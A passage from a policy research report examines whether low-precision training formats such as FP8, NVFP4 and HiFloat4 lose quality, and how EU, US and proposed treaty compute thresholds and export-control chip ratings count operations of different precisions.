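The best precision does not depend on the compute budget if the developer can choose the model's size freely, but if the size is fixed, it rises slowly with the amount of training data. This is because a small model trained on a great deal of text is short of capacity, and low precision reduces its capacity further. Developers often train small models for far longer than is efficient because small models cost less to run afterwards. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, a hundred times the ratio that would have made the best use of its training compute.

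The experiments by Kumar and colleagues differ from real low-precision training in two ways that have opposite effects on the measured quality loss. They rounded to integers with a single scale factor for a whole matrix of activations, while today's chips use finer scaling. They also rounded only in the forward pass, about a third of the arithmetic, and left the backward pass in high precision. They warn that the fitted constants depend heavily on architecture and data, and they present the trends as the finding.

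### How later work changed the law

*Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) criticizes Kumar and colleagues for describing a format by its bit width alone, because two 8-bit formats that divide their bits differently can give different losses. In Kumar and colleagues' own tests, floating-point models reached a lower loss than the integer formula predicted, and the difference became clearer at 4 bits. The 19% in the table is therefore too pessimistic for the formats that chips use.

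Castro, Panferov and colleagues (2025), in *Quartet*, dealt with the backward pass. Their law has two efficiency factors, both between 0 and 1:

loss = (A / (N × eff_N)^α + B / (D × eff_D)^β)^γ + E

Rounding in the forward pass lowers eff_N, so the model acts as if it had fewer parameters. Rounding in the backward pass makes the gradients less reliable and lowers eff_D, so the model learns as if it had trained on fewer tokens. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* gives this split some theoretical support. It analyses a much simpler kind of model and finds that low precision reduces both the effective model size and the effective amount of data, and adds a separate error.

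Castro and colleagues ran every matrix multiplication in the model's linear layers in MXFP4 and fitted the two factors on models with 30 million parameters. Relative to FP8 training, which they treat as lossless, the factors were 0.64 for parameters and 0.94 for data. Their 4-bit models thus kept about three times the share of their parameters that Kumar and colleagues' formula gives at 4 bits.

Much of that improvement comes from software. Castro and colleagues compared several ways of rounding numbers to MXFP4 and found that parameter efficiency ranged from 0.44 to 0.65 in the forward pass, while data efficiency ranged from 0.18 to 0.85 in the backward pass. The method that did best in the forward pass did worst in the backward pass, where stochastic rounding did best. Stochastic rounding rounds 2.3 up to 3 in 30% of cases and down to 2 in the other 70%, so the average is correct. Rounding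 to the nearest value gives a smaller error each time, but the errors can lean in one direction and accumulate over a long run. Because the format was MXFP4 throughout, these results show that a quality figure for "4-bit training" depends on the training recipe as well as the format, and it can go out of date when a better recipe is published.

Castro and colleagues argue that developers should not insist on lossless training, because a 4-bit run is faster and the developer can use the saved time to train a larger model or train on more data. That argument holds for a developer short of chips, but not for one limited by a cap that counts every operation equally, because the extra parameters and tokens use up the allowance.

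### FP8, MXFP8 and HiFloat8

The best-known FP8 model is DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek ran the large matrix multiplications in FP8 and kept the embeddings (which turn tokens into numbers), the output layer, the normalisation steps and the attention operations in BF16 or FP32. V3 shows that FP8 training can produce a strong model, but how much quality was lost is unclear because there is no published BF16 run of the same model for comparison.

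The strongest comparison is for MXFP8. In *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (2025), Nvidia researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens in both MXFP8 and BF16. The two runs differed by less than 0.5% in perplexity throughout and scored the same on downstream tests. Because perplexity is the exponential of the loss, the loss differed by less than about 0.005, or a quarter of a percent if the loss is near 2. MXFP8 worked in all the layers they tested, so they didn't need to keep any linear layers in BF16. They simulated the format by converting BF16 numbers to MXFP8 and back before each multiplication, which reproduces the rounding but not the speed.

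Smaller tests gave similar results. *MOSS* (2025) reports nearly identical loss curves for FP8 and BF16 versions of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) found the same over 160 billion tokens with a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The Qwen test was easier because it continued training a finished model and skipped the early phase. In *MOSS*, FP8 runs were 34% faster than BF16 runs, well short of the doubling listed on a chip's specification sheet. An inspector who assumed equal utilisation for both formats would overstate the operations in such an FP8 run by about 50%.

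These results are better than the 83% that Kumar and colleagues' formula gives at 8 bits. Finer scaling is a likely reason. With that correction, there is a strong case for treating an FP8 operation as nearly equal to a BF16 one, at least at these sizes.

HiFloat8 (HiF8) has been tested less. Luo and colleagues tested it in simulation on image classifiers and language models, because no chip could run the format when they published their paper in 2024. HiF8 is as precise as E4M3 for mid-sized values, so software that scales most numbers into that range should get similar results. This is an inference from the format's layout, and a test on the scale of Nvidia's 15-trillion-token run would settle whether it is right.

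### NVFP4 and MXFP4

Nvidia's NVFP4 report also describes the longest published comparison in a 4-bit format. Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, once in NVFP4 and once in FP8. The model combines Transformer layers with Mamba layers, which need less compute on long inputs. The NVFP4 model's loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's for most of the run. The gap widened to slightly more than 1.5% in the last fifth of training, when the developer gradually shrinks the updates so that the model settles.

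| Test | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 62.62 | 62.58 |
| Mathematics, average | 86.20 | 86.88 |
| Commonsense, average | 77.29 | 76.75 |
| Code, average | 59.52 | 56.67 |

Test scores are too imprecise to measure a gap this small. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) ran the same 4-bit training recipe three times. MMLU-Pro scores differed across the three runs by 6% for one model and 10% for another, while training losses differed by 0.06% or less. A test that varies that much between identical runs cannot show whether a format reduced quality by 1%, so "no difference on benchmarks" is weak evidence that a format is lossless.

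Nvidia needed four techniques to get this result, and removing any of them made the 12-billion-parameter run worse. The first was to keep 16% of the linear layers in BF16, those in the first two and last eight of the model's 62 blocks. When Nvidia put every linear layer into NVFP4, training diverged, meaning the loss shot up and the run failed. The second was stochastic rounding of the gradients. The third was a random Hadamard transform, which mixes each group of numbers so that one extreme value is spread over its neighbours. Applying the same transform to both matrices in a multiplication cancels its effect on the product. The fourth was to give the parameters the same scales in the forward and backward passes. Attention, embeddings and the output layer also stayed in higher precision.

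Agrusa and colleagues at Nvidia and the Institute of Science and Technology Austria combined these techniques with newer ones and compared NVFP4 with BF16 over a trillion tokens. The gap was under 1.2% for a model with 8 billion parameters and under 0.81% for a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 32 billion parameters at a time. Their recipe improved on Nvidia's 2025 recipe by 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points, respectively. They too had to keep the last 15% of layers in BF16. With all layers in NVFP4, the 8-billion-parameter model trained normally for 300 billion tokens and then diverged.

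So a run that a developer calls "NVFP4" still does a substantial share of its work in BF16. On a B200, NVFP4 is four times as fast as BF16. If 15% of the operations stay in BF16, they take up about 41% of the time the chip spends on matrix multiplication, and the whole run is about 2.8 times as fast as a BF16 one. Some runs might also change format partway. Nvidia found that switching from NVFP4 to BF16 for the final phase narrowed the loss gap, and recommends this where a low loss is critical.

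*Full-Stack FP4* (2026) extends 4-bit arithmetic to attention and to the optimiser, which updates the parameters. After training on 64 billion tokens, its 3-billion-parameter model had a loss of 2.286, 0.84% higher than the 2.267 reached in BF16. That is an impressive result for so much 4-bit arithmetic, but Agrusa and colleagues' model trained for about five times as long before it began to fail.

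### HiFloat4 and evenly spaced formats

The 4-bit elements in MXFP4 and NVFP4 are unevenly spaced, with wider gaps between larger values. *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, shows that rounding to these unevenly spaced values makes numbers shrink on average. For example, the neighbours of 2 are 1.5 and 3, so any value between 1.75 and 2.5 rounds to 2. If values are spread evenly across that range, they average 2.125, so rounding makes them 0.125 too small on average. The same happens around 4, where the average error is 0.25. Because each layer's output feeds the next, the shrinkage multiplies through the network. Hadamard transforms can make it worse by moving more numbers into the ranges where rounding shrinks them on average.

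A format with evenly spaced values has no lopsided ranges. Zhao and colleagues trained models with even spacing and with Nvidia-style spacing, and compared both with BF16.

| Model | Nvidia-style spacing | Even spacing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 1.26% | 0.97% |
| 7.9 billion, mixture of experts | 2.36% | 1.85% |
| 124 billion, mixture of experts | 1.73% | 1.39% |

Zhao and colleagues tried to imitate even spacing on Nvidia's format by using only its lower values, but this did worse than using the full range. Huawei's HiFloat4 has evenly spaced elements, and they name the upcoming Ascend 960 as a promising chip for their method.

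In *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs*, Huawei's own researchers trained three models on 50 billion tokens each and measured the gap in loss relative to BF16. Each format used the recipe that suited it best.

| Model | MXFP4 | NVFP4 | HiFloat4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPangu-1B | 1.75% | 1.26% | 1.25% |
| Llama3-8B | 1.44% | 0.99% | 0.85% |
| Qwen3-MoE-30B | 1.55% | 0.99% | 0.88% |

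The experiments used the 4-bit format for every linear layer except the embedding and output layers, so between 77% and 96% of the compute was in 4-bit. All three formats were simulated on older Ascend chips that multiply in BF16.

The differences between HiFloat4 and NVFP4 are small enough to be chance, and the researchers do not rely on them. Their main claim is that HiFloat4 needs fewer special techniques. On the 1-billion-parameter model, it reached a gap of 1.55% with none, while NVFP4 diverged unless the software added a scale factor for the whole matrix. The comparison is a little unfair to NVFP4, since that scale factor is a normal part of how Nvidia uses the format. More importantly, the recipes did not transfer between formats, as stochastic rounding helped NVFP4 and MXFP4 but made HiFloat4 worse. A test that used one side's recipe for both sides' formats could therefore produce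 a misleading ranking.

The short length of the runs is a bigger problem. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of competing 4-bit recipes does not settle until well after 150 billion tokens, and that weaker recipes often look better at first. Huawei's runs stopped at 50 billion, and its researchers expect the gaps to be larger in a long run. The results support the claim that HiFloat4 trains about as well as NVFP4, but not that it trains better.

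### Integer and near-binary training

Integer formats have been used in training for longer than 4-bit floating-point formats. Castro and colleagues describe an INT8 method, JetFire, that trained Transformers to about the same accuracy as FP16 and ran about 40% faster overall. JetFire divides matrices into small blocks and gives each its own scale, much as DeepSeek later did with FP8.

At 4 bits, older integer methods did badly in Castro and colleagues' tests. The best of them, LUQ, had a parameter efficiency of 0.50 and a data efficiency of only 0.15. Another, designed for INT4, failed at four of the five data volumes tested. The integer grid itself does not seem to be the cause, since Zhao and colleagues' evenly spaced recipe, which works with INT4-style values, beat the floating-point version. Four-bit integers that share a scale across every 16 numbers are another block-scaled format.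 A cap that covered only floating-point operations could therefore leave out a training method that works at least as well as one it covers.

The term "1-bit model" often describes a model's parameters and not the arithmetic used to train it. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) studies models whose parameters average very few bits each, including the shared scales. As Kumar and colleagues point out, rounding only the parameters saves no training compute, since the chip still multiplies them by activations in high precision. *QuEST* (2025) trains models stably with both parameters and activations at 1 bit, but it rounds only in the forward pass. The backward pass, about two-thirds of the arithmetic, stays in higher precision, so an inspector should count most of such a run as 16-bit training, even if the finished model is called 1-bit.

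QuEST also found that the best trade-off between bits and parameters lies near 4 bits, lower than the 7 to 8 that Kumar and colleagues calculated. The two results measure slightly different things, because QuEST concerns the resources needed to store and run a finished model. Like the rest of the evidence, though, they suggest that better methods move the point of diminishing returns towards fewer bits.

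### How far the evidence reaches

The two largest comparisons, Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter MXFP8 run and its 12-billion-parameter NVFP4 run, each took about 7 × 10^23 operations per run, counting 6 operations per parameter per token. That is just under the 10^24 FLOP at which MIRI's draft agreement would ban training, so the existing evidence covers nearly the whole range that agreement would permit. The evidence falls far short of the 10^27 FLOP at which other proposals would ban training, which is about 1,400 times the size of these runs. By the same formula, DeepSeek-V3 took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations. Huawei's largest HiFloat4 run took about 2 × 10^21.

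Extrapolating to larger training runs is risky because model size and the amount of data have opposite effects on the quality gap. Zhao and colleagues trained a series of models with 10 to 324 million parameters and found that the gap between 4-bit and BF16 training shrinks as compute grows. The gap Huawei measured for HiFloat4 also fell as the number of active parameters rose. But within a single run, the gap tends to widen as the model sees more tokens. *Elucidating the Design Space of FP4 training* (2025) warns that 4-bit training may behave differently at different scales. A developer training a very large model on a moderate amount of data might lose less quality than the published figures suggest, while one training a small model on a very large amount might lose more, as Kumar and colleagues' law also implies.

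Most of these researchers were testing formats that their employers sell. Nvidia found its NVFP4 better than MXFP4, and Huawei found its HiFloat4 as good as NVFP4 or slightly better. Yet the two companies broadly agree about NVFP4, and Huawei, as a competitor, had no obvious reason to make it look good. For models with 8 billion parameters, Nvidia's researchers measured a loss 1.2% to 1.5% above BF16's over a trillion tokens, and Huawei's measured a gap of 0.99% over 50 billion. Ant Group measured somewhat larger gaps of 1.3% to 2.4% for Nvidia-style spacing, but it used its own recipe with scales that differ from NVFP4's. Across these measurements, the loss of a well-run 4-bit format is about 1% to 2% above BF16's. Given how many extra tokens Nvidia needed to make up one percentage point, closing that gap could take tens of percent more compute.

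### How quickly developers adopt new formats

Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) looked at which number formats developers have used in practice. Epoch AI used a script and a language model to search technical reports and published code for the training formats of 837 notable models released between 2008 and 2025, and identified the format for 272 of them. The script was wrong on 8 of 194 entries that staff had labelled by hand. A larger set, with formats for 570 models, showed very similar trends.

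Developers adopted FP16 and BF16 at about the same pace. Each format gained early users in its first two years, was used in half of new models in about the third year, and became the default within five. Based on that pattern, Epoch AI wrote in May 2025 that FP8 could be the standard by around 2028. It expected 4-bit training to follow if developers could make it stable.

Developments since then fit the forecast for FP8 and suggest that 4-bit training is arriving sooner than it would if formats were adopted strictly one cycle after another. Nvidia described FP8 training as "now widely adopted" in September 2025, and Zhao and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3 and Ant Group's trillion-parameter Ling model among the large systems that use it. In December 2025, Nvidia announced that it was using its 4-bit format, NVFP4, to train the two larger models in its Nemotron 3 family, Super and Ultra. By Epoch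 AI's estimate, FP8 was then still more than two years from becoming standard.

Hardware will influence how quickly developers switch from BF16 to FP8. Nvidia's Rubin chips run FP8 much faster than BF16, which gives developers a stronger reason to switch than the H100 did. Developers who depend on Huawei chips could not train in native FP8 before this year's Ascend 950.

Epoch AI's data cannot show which formats the largest recent models use. Epoch AI found no format for about two-thirds of the 837 models in its dataset, and it notes that these include many prominent models, whose developers now publish little about training. The first models trained in past formats tended to be among the largest of their year, so FP8 and 4-bit training may already be more common among the largest models than published data show.

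## Why do existing rules count every operation the same?

Existing rules count every operation as one, whatever its number format, because regulators use compute to measure how large a model is and how much data it was trained on, and number format changes neither. These rules determine which developers must report to a regulator or apply for an export licence, so a counting error in them does less damage than it would under an international ban.

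### The European Union's rule

The clearest wording is in paragraph 125 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025): "all operations should be counted equally, independently of floating-point precision." This rule applies whether a developer counts from the model's architecture or from its hardware. The guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the EU AI Act, including its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. They do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission follows this interpretation when enforcing the Act, which it has had the power to do since 2 August 2026.

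The Commission gives no reason for paragraph 125. It uses compute because compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so one threshold can replace separate thresholds for parameters and examples. Counting operations equally follows naturally, since neither quantity depends on the number format.

The guidelines also have a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, which helps determine whether a model is "general-purpose". The Commission based it on estimates for eight unnamed models. For six of them it calculated 6 × parameters × tokens, which does not require knowing the number format. One of the six has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

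The Commission's estimate for a model trained for 370,000 H100-hours depended on the number format. It assumed 50% utilisation and a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, which is the H100's 16-bit speed, and arrived at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If the developer had trained in FP8, the correct peak would have been twice as high and the total about 1.3 × 10^24. The Commission's formula uses the chip's "peak theoretical performance" but does not require that peak to match the format used. A treaty could add this requirement in one clause.

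### Where the rule came from

An industry group recommended equal counting before Europe did. In May 2024 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, published *Measuring Training Compute*, a short brief that recommends it because the "primary driver of capabilities is the total number of operations". The brief covers both integer and floating-point operations, and acknowledges that the work a chip does may differ with precision. It cites "expert consensus" but no data.

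Heim and Koessler advised regulators to follow the Forum's guidance. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, gave the same advice and turned the guidance into draft instructions for the EU. The Commission then drew on the expert pool behind that study when it wrote its guidelines. Most of the agreement between these documents traces back to one brief, so it is weaker evidence than it looks.

Erben and colleagues argue that regulators should count FP32, FP16 and FP8 operations equally, because a model trained in FP32 performs only marginally better than one trained in FP16 with the same number of operations. They cite no experiment for this claim, and their comparison doesn't cover formats below 16 bits. Later training results support their conclusion for FP8.

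The Forum's members had little to gain from recommending equal counting, since a rule that discounted FP8 operations would have let them train larger models before reaching a reporting threshold. Other parts of the brief are more convenient for them. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) criticise the Forum for leaving out discarded versions of a model and recomputation, in which a chip repeats a calculation to avoid storing the result. They call these exclusions loopholes but do not object to equal counting.

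Epoch AI, whose database supplies much of the evidence for choosing thresholds, also counts every operation the same. *Estimation*, its guide to the database, explains that it applies no multiplier for the possibility that operations are "more valuable" in some formats. A multiplier would add little to the database, because even the entries labeled "Confident" may be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. However, negotiators who choose a cap by looking at past models will be using unweighted figures, and if they then weight operations in the treaty, they will have to recalculate the cap.

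### The American texts

The US texts cited here all state their thresholds as total operations, and none mentions precision. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". A lower threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences.

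The most detailed American definition was in an export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025). The rule created an entry on the US control list, ECCN 4E091, for the parameters of unpublished models trained with 10^26 operations or more, and would have required a licence to export them to any country. It defined operations as "mathematical operations" used in training, to be counted "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations". In a worked example for a single-layer model, the Bureau derived the usual formula of 6 × parameters × data, "assuming floating point arithmetic".

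The phrase about implementation most naturally means that a developer should count the operations that the training method requires, however the chips carry them out. Such wording could matter more under a cap than it did for export licences, because a chip can sometimes get two low-precision products from one high-precision multiplication. For example, it can calculate 3 × 5 and 2 × 5 together by multiplying 3,002 by 5 and reading both answers, 15 and 10, from 15,010. An inspector who counted multiplications performed would count one, while one who followed the Bureau's definition would count two. Developers have little reason to do this today because AI chips already run low-precision formats faster, but a cap on the number of multiplications performed would give them a reason.

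The Department of Commerce has not enforced the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it planned to rescind and replace it, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

State laws now use the 10^26 threshold. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the total includes operations from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

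New York's original RAISE Act covered models that exceeded both 10^26 "computational operations" and $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026 that closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the cost test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that it uses California's phrase "integer or floating-point operations".

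The European Union also amended the AI Act in July 2026. The amendments include new definitions for smaller companies and a narrower definition of "safety component", neither of which affects how developers count operations.

### Would a run in INT8 count?

The EU's threshold is in floating-point operations, and INT8 is not a floating-point format. This could matter because Transformers trained with JetFire, an INT8 method, have already reached about the same accuracy as with FP16. Suppose a developer trains a model with twice as many operations as a law's threshold, 90% of them in INT8 and the rest in BF16. The table shows how much of that run would count under a literal reading of each text.

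| Text | Threshold | Operations covered | Share of the run counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | floating-point | 10% |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 | integer or floating-point | 100% |
| ECCN 4E091 (not enforced) | 10^26 | mathematical | 100% |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | integer or floating-point | 100% |
| New York RAISE Act, original | 10^26 and $100 million | computational | 100% |
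| New York RAISE Act, amended | 10^26 | integer or floating-point | 100% |

Under the EU's text, the run would come to a fifth of the threshold instead of twice it. The Act's definition, which Law Insider's *floating-point operation definition* reproduces, covers any "mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". An INT8 run does very little floating-point work when it rescales its results. In a layer with 1,024 inputs, rescaling each output once adds about one floating-point operation for every 2,000 integer ones.

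The Act can reasonably be read to cover INT8 anyway. Article 51 refers to the computation used for training "measured in floating point operations", which could set the unit of measurement without restricting which arithmetic counts. The Commission's instruction to count "all operations" equally supports this reading, as does its formula of 6 × parameters × tokens, which gives the same total for an INT8 run as for a BF16 one. But the rest of the instruction concerns only "floating-point precision", and the Court of Justice could read the Act literally and exclude INT8 operations. In either case, the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, an option that a treaty relying on a FLOP total alone would lack.

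The line between integer and floating-point arithmetic is also hard to draw for the newest formats. The Act describes floating-point numbers as typically "an integer of fixed precision scaled by an integer exponent of a fixed base". That closely fits the Microscaling standard's 8-bit *integer* format, in which 32 whole numbers share a power-of-two scale. It fits HiFloat8 less well, because its number of mantissa bits varies. At 4 bits, some chip designs convert both NVFP4 and HiFloat4 numbers to 5-bit integers before multiplying them. A developer's lawyer could argue that these are integer operations too, and that most of a 4-bit run falls outside a cap on FLOP.

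A cap that ignored integer operations would leave a loophole that helps some chip owners more than others. Nvidia's Rubin is very slow in INT8, so its owners would gain nothing. Owners of Huawei's Ascend 910C would have a reason to train in INT8, the only 8-bit format their chips can multiply directly.

Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that the EU write "operations" without naming a type, to allow for changes in technology and to match the American wording. This is good advice for a treaty, and the Bureau's "mathematical operations" is a workable way to follow it. "Integer or floating-point" covers everything developers use now, but might leave out a future system that stores numbers as logarithms, for example. Drafters will need to choose the term carefully, since people in the field often write "FLOP" when they mean any operation. Even Casper and colleagues, in a paper about closing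 accounting loopholes, describe the Bureau's threshold as 10^26 floating-point operations.

### The same permitted model for every state

The best argument for equal counting in a treaty is that it allows every state to train the same model. Under the 10^24 limit in MIRI's draft agreement, a developer with a model of 10 billion parameters may train it on

10^24 / (6 × 10^10) ≈ 1.67 × 10^13 tokens,

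or about 17 trillion. This is true for an American company using FP8 on H100s, a Chinese company using BF16 on Ascend 910Cs, and anyone using HiFloat8 on an Ascend 950. The formula has no term for precision, so a developer cannot enlarge its allowance by changing formats, and neither side gets a larger model because its chipmaker designed a particular format.

For formats of 8 bits or more, the permitted models should also be about equally good, although there is less evidence for HiFloat8 than for Nvidia's formats.

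Equal counting also saves negotiators work, because they do not have to list approved formats or agree on a figure for the quality of each one. The rule stays the same when Huawei introduces HiFloat4 on its next chip or Nvidia replaces NVFP4. If a better recipe for 4-bit training appears next year, no one has to reopen the treaty to correct a conversion rate between formats. A developer who trains mostly in NVFP4 and switches to BF16 at the end does not have to report when it switched, at least if it calculates its operations from the model's architecture.

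### Are 4-bit operations worth less?

Equal counting overstates the value of 4-bit training, which could need tens of percent more compute to match BF16. Two developers who both stop at the cap will have the same number of parameters and tokens, but the one who trained in BF16 will have a better model than the one who trained in 4-bit.

When the Commission adopted the rule of counting every operation the same, nobody had shown that it worked at 4 bits. The Forum mentions FP16 and FP8, Erben and colleagues go down to FP8, and Nvidia reported its 10-trillion-token comparison of NVFP4 with FP8 after the Commission had published its guidelines. Paragraph 125 of the guidelines nonetheless covers all precisions, and the rule later turned out to be roughly right at 4 bits.

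The Forum's own reasoning makes this a fair criticism. It leaves recomputation out of the total because repeated calculations do not make the model more capable. If contribution to capability decides what counts, an operation that contributes 20% less should count for 20% less. Equal counting has a firmer basis in Casper and colleagues' approach, which counts all the compute a developer uses, whether or not it was necessary. That approach does not depend on any claim about the quality of FP8 or NVFP4, but it would also count recomputation and failed runs, which the Commission currently excludes.

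For a treaty meant to limit dangerous capabilities, counting a 4-bit operation the same as a BF16 one errs on the safe side. No published result suggests that an operation in a low-bit format trains a model substantially better than one in BF16, so an equal count should rarely understate how much useful training took place. A weight below one could understate it. If negotiators counted an NVFP4 operation as 0.7 of a BF16 one, and Nvidia then improved its training recipe until the two were equally useful, NVFP4 users could do about 43% more training than the cap intended.

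The error from equal counting disadvantages developers who train in 4-bit formats, but they can avoid it by training in FP8 or BF16. That is easy for a company with plenty of chips. A company that needs 4-bit speed to reach the cap at all ends up with a slightly weaker model than its rivals may legally train. This is unfair, but the unfairness is small by the standards of compute thresholds, since the Commission accepts estimates that are off by 30%.

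Heim and Koessler similarly consider the details of measurement not critical, because the compute used in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. Their argument works less well for a cap. They want compute thresholds to serve as a first filter, after which regulators test the model itself and can drop requirements that prove unnecessary. A cap bans runs above the limit without this second step. It also stops the growth that made a 20% discrepancy unimportant, since every leading developer would train right up to the same limit.

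Below 4 bits, the overstatement would probably grow. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators count the operations actually performed for near-binary models. They also sketch a much lower count based on energy use, which is hard to reconcile with treating all precisions equally. The choice between these counts affects only a minority of the operations in current near-binary methods, which keep the backward pass in higher precision.

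### What the count leaves out

An unweighted cap does not limit how quickly developers can train. With 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, a run of 10^24 operations takes about 29 days in BF16 and 15 in FP8. With 1,000 Rubin chips, it takes about seven days in BF16 and less than two in FP8. All four runs are equally legal. In a year, the H100 owner could complete about 12 such runs in BF16 or 25 in FP8.

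The extra runs matter because developers learn from them. The Commission's guidelines let developers leave out of the count any exploratory research that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans". If a treaty copied that exclusion, a company that finished its permitted run in half the time could use the time saved for uncounted experiments. Faster formats would then speed up research into more efficient training, which would make each permitted operation more valuable.

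Weighting operations by bit length would not solve this, because the FP8 user could then train a model twice as large in the same 29 days instead of doing extra runs. A limit on the machines would limit the number of runs, and most treaty proposals also include one. A cost threshold would also capture some of the difference, since a developer who rents chips pays by the hour. Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for compute and cost, either of which would trigger a law's requirements. New York's original law had both thresholds but covered only models that exceeded both, so a cheap run could escape regardless of its size.

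In a 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security counted operations without regard to number format when regulating a model's parameters, but kept its existing performance rating for the chips that train models. That rating counts an operation on 16-bit numbers twice as much as one on 8-bit numbers.

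## How does the US export-control measure weight operations by bit length?

The US rating for chips, Total Processing Performance (TPP), multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Officials use it to decide which chips need an export licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reprints the control-list entry, ECCN 3A090. Its technical notes define the rating as

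TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulates (MACs) per second. The 2 is there because a MAC counts as two operations.

If the two numbers in a multiplication have different lengths, the longer one sets the bit length. Multiplying 2-bit parameters by 8-bit activations has a bit length of 8. If the formula gives different results for the formats a chip supports, the highest is the chip's rating. The formula uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims in its published documents, not the speed the chip achieves in practice.

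The notes also exclude sparsity, so Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of 40,000 in FP8, not the 80,000 that its advertised sparse speed would give. Integer operations count the same as floating-point ones. In the notes' example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 600 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s.

### Why the H100 gets the same rating in FP16 and FP8

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second in FP16 and about 1,980 trillion in FP8. Multiplying each rate, in trillions, by the format's bit length gives the same result, 15,840 (990 × 16 and 1,980 × 8).

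A regulator has good reason to want a chip's FP8 and FP16 ratings to match, because officials decide on a licence before the sale, when they can't know which format the buyer will use. A plain count of operations would rate an H100 at 990 in FP16 or 1,980 in FP8, so a limit of 1,500 would permit or ban the chip depending on which figure the exporter chose. Weighting by bit length also gives the same rating to a chip that runs only FP8 and one that runs only FP16, if both process the same number of bits per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security controls chips to limit who can build large training clusters, and the capacity of the hardware is what matters for that purpose.

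The 2022 version of the control used a similar measure, "bits × TOPS". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced it with TPP after commenters pointed out that there were several ways to calculate TOPS. The same rule describes the definition of a supercomputer, which also treats one 64-bit operation as equal to two 32-bit operations. The definition requires at least 100 quadrillion operations per second at 64 bits or 200 quadrillion at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. But the rule's entry for less sensitive chips, 3A991.p, doesn't weight operations by bit length and sets its threshold at 8 trillion operations per second of any length.

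### The thresholds in late 2026

ECCN 3A090 combines TPP with performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor dies in square millimetres.

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

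The Bureau added density in 2023 to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match the power of one restricted chip. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 and a die area of 300 mm² has a density of 6.7 and falls under the stricter entry. A chip with the same TPP and a die area of 800 mm² has a density of 2.5, and neither entry covers it. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800.

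A higher threshold applies when officials review applications to export chips to China. Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) has reviewed applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, if they meet certain conditions. Before that, its default was to refuse them. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a vendor's blog post, calculates a TPP of 15,832 for Nvidia's H200 and 20,800 for AMD's MI325X, which puts the MI325X 1% under the limit.

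The latest change came on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences for chips going to data centres that rent out significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries. It also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion rule of January 2025. None of the changes listed in Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), alters the TPP thresholds.

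### How earlier export rules treated short numbers

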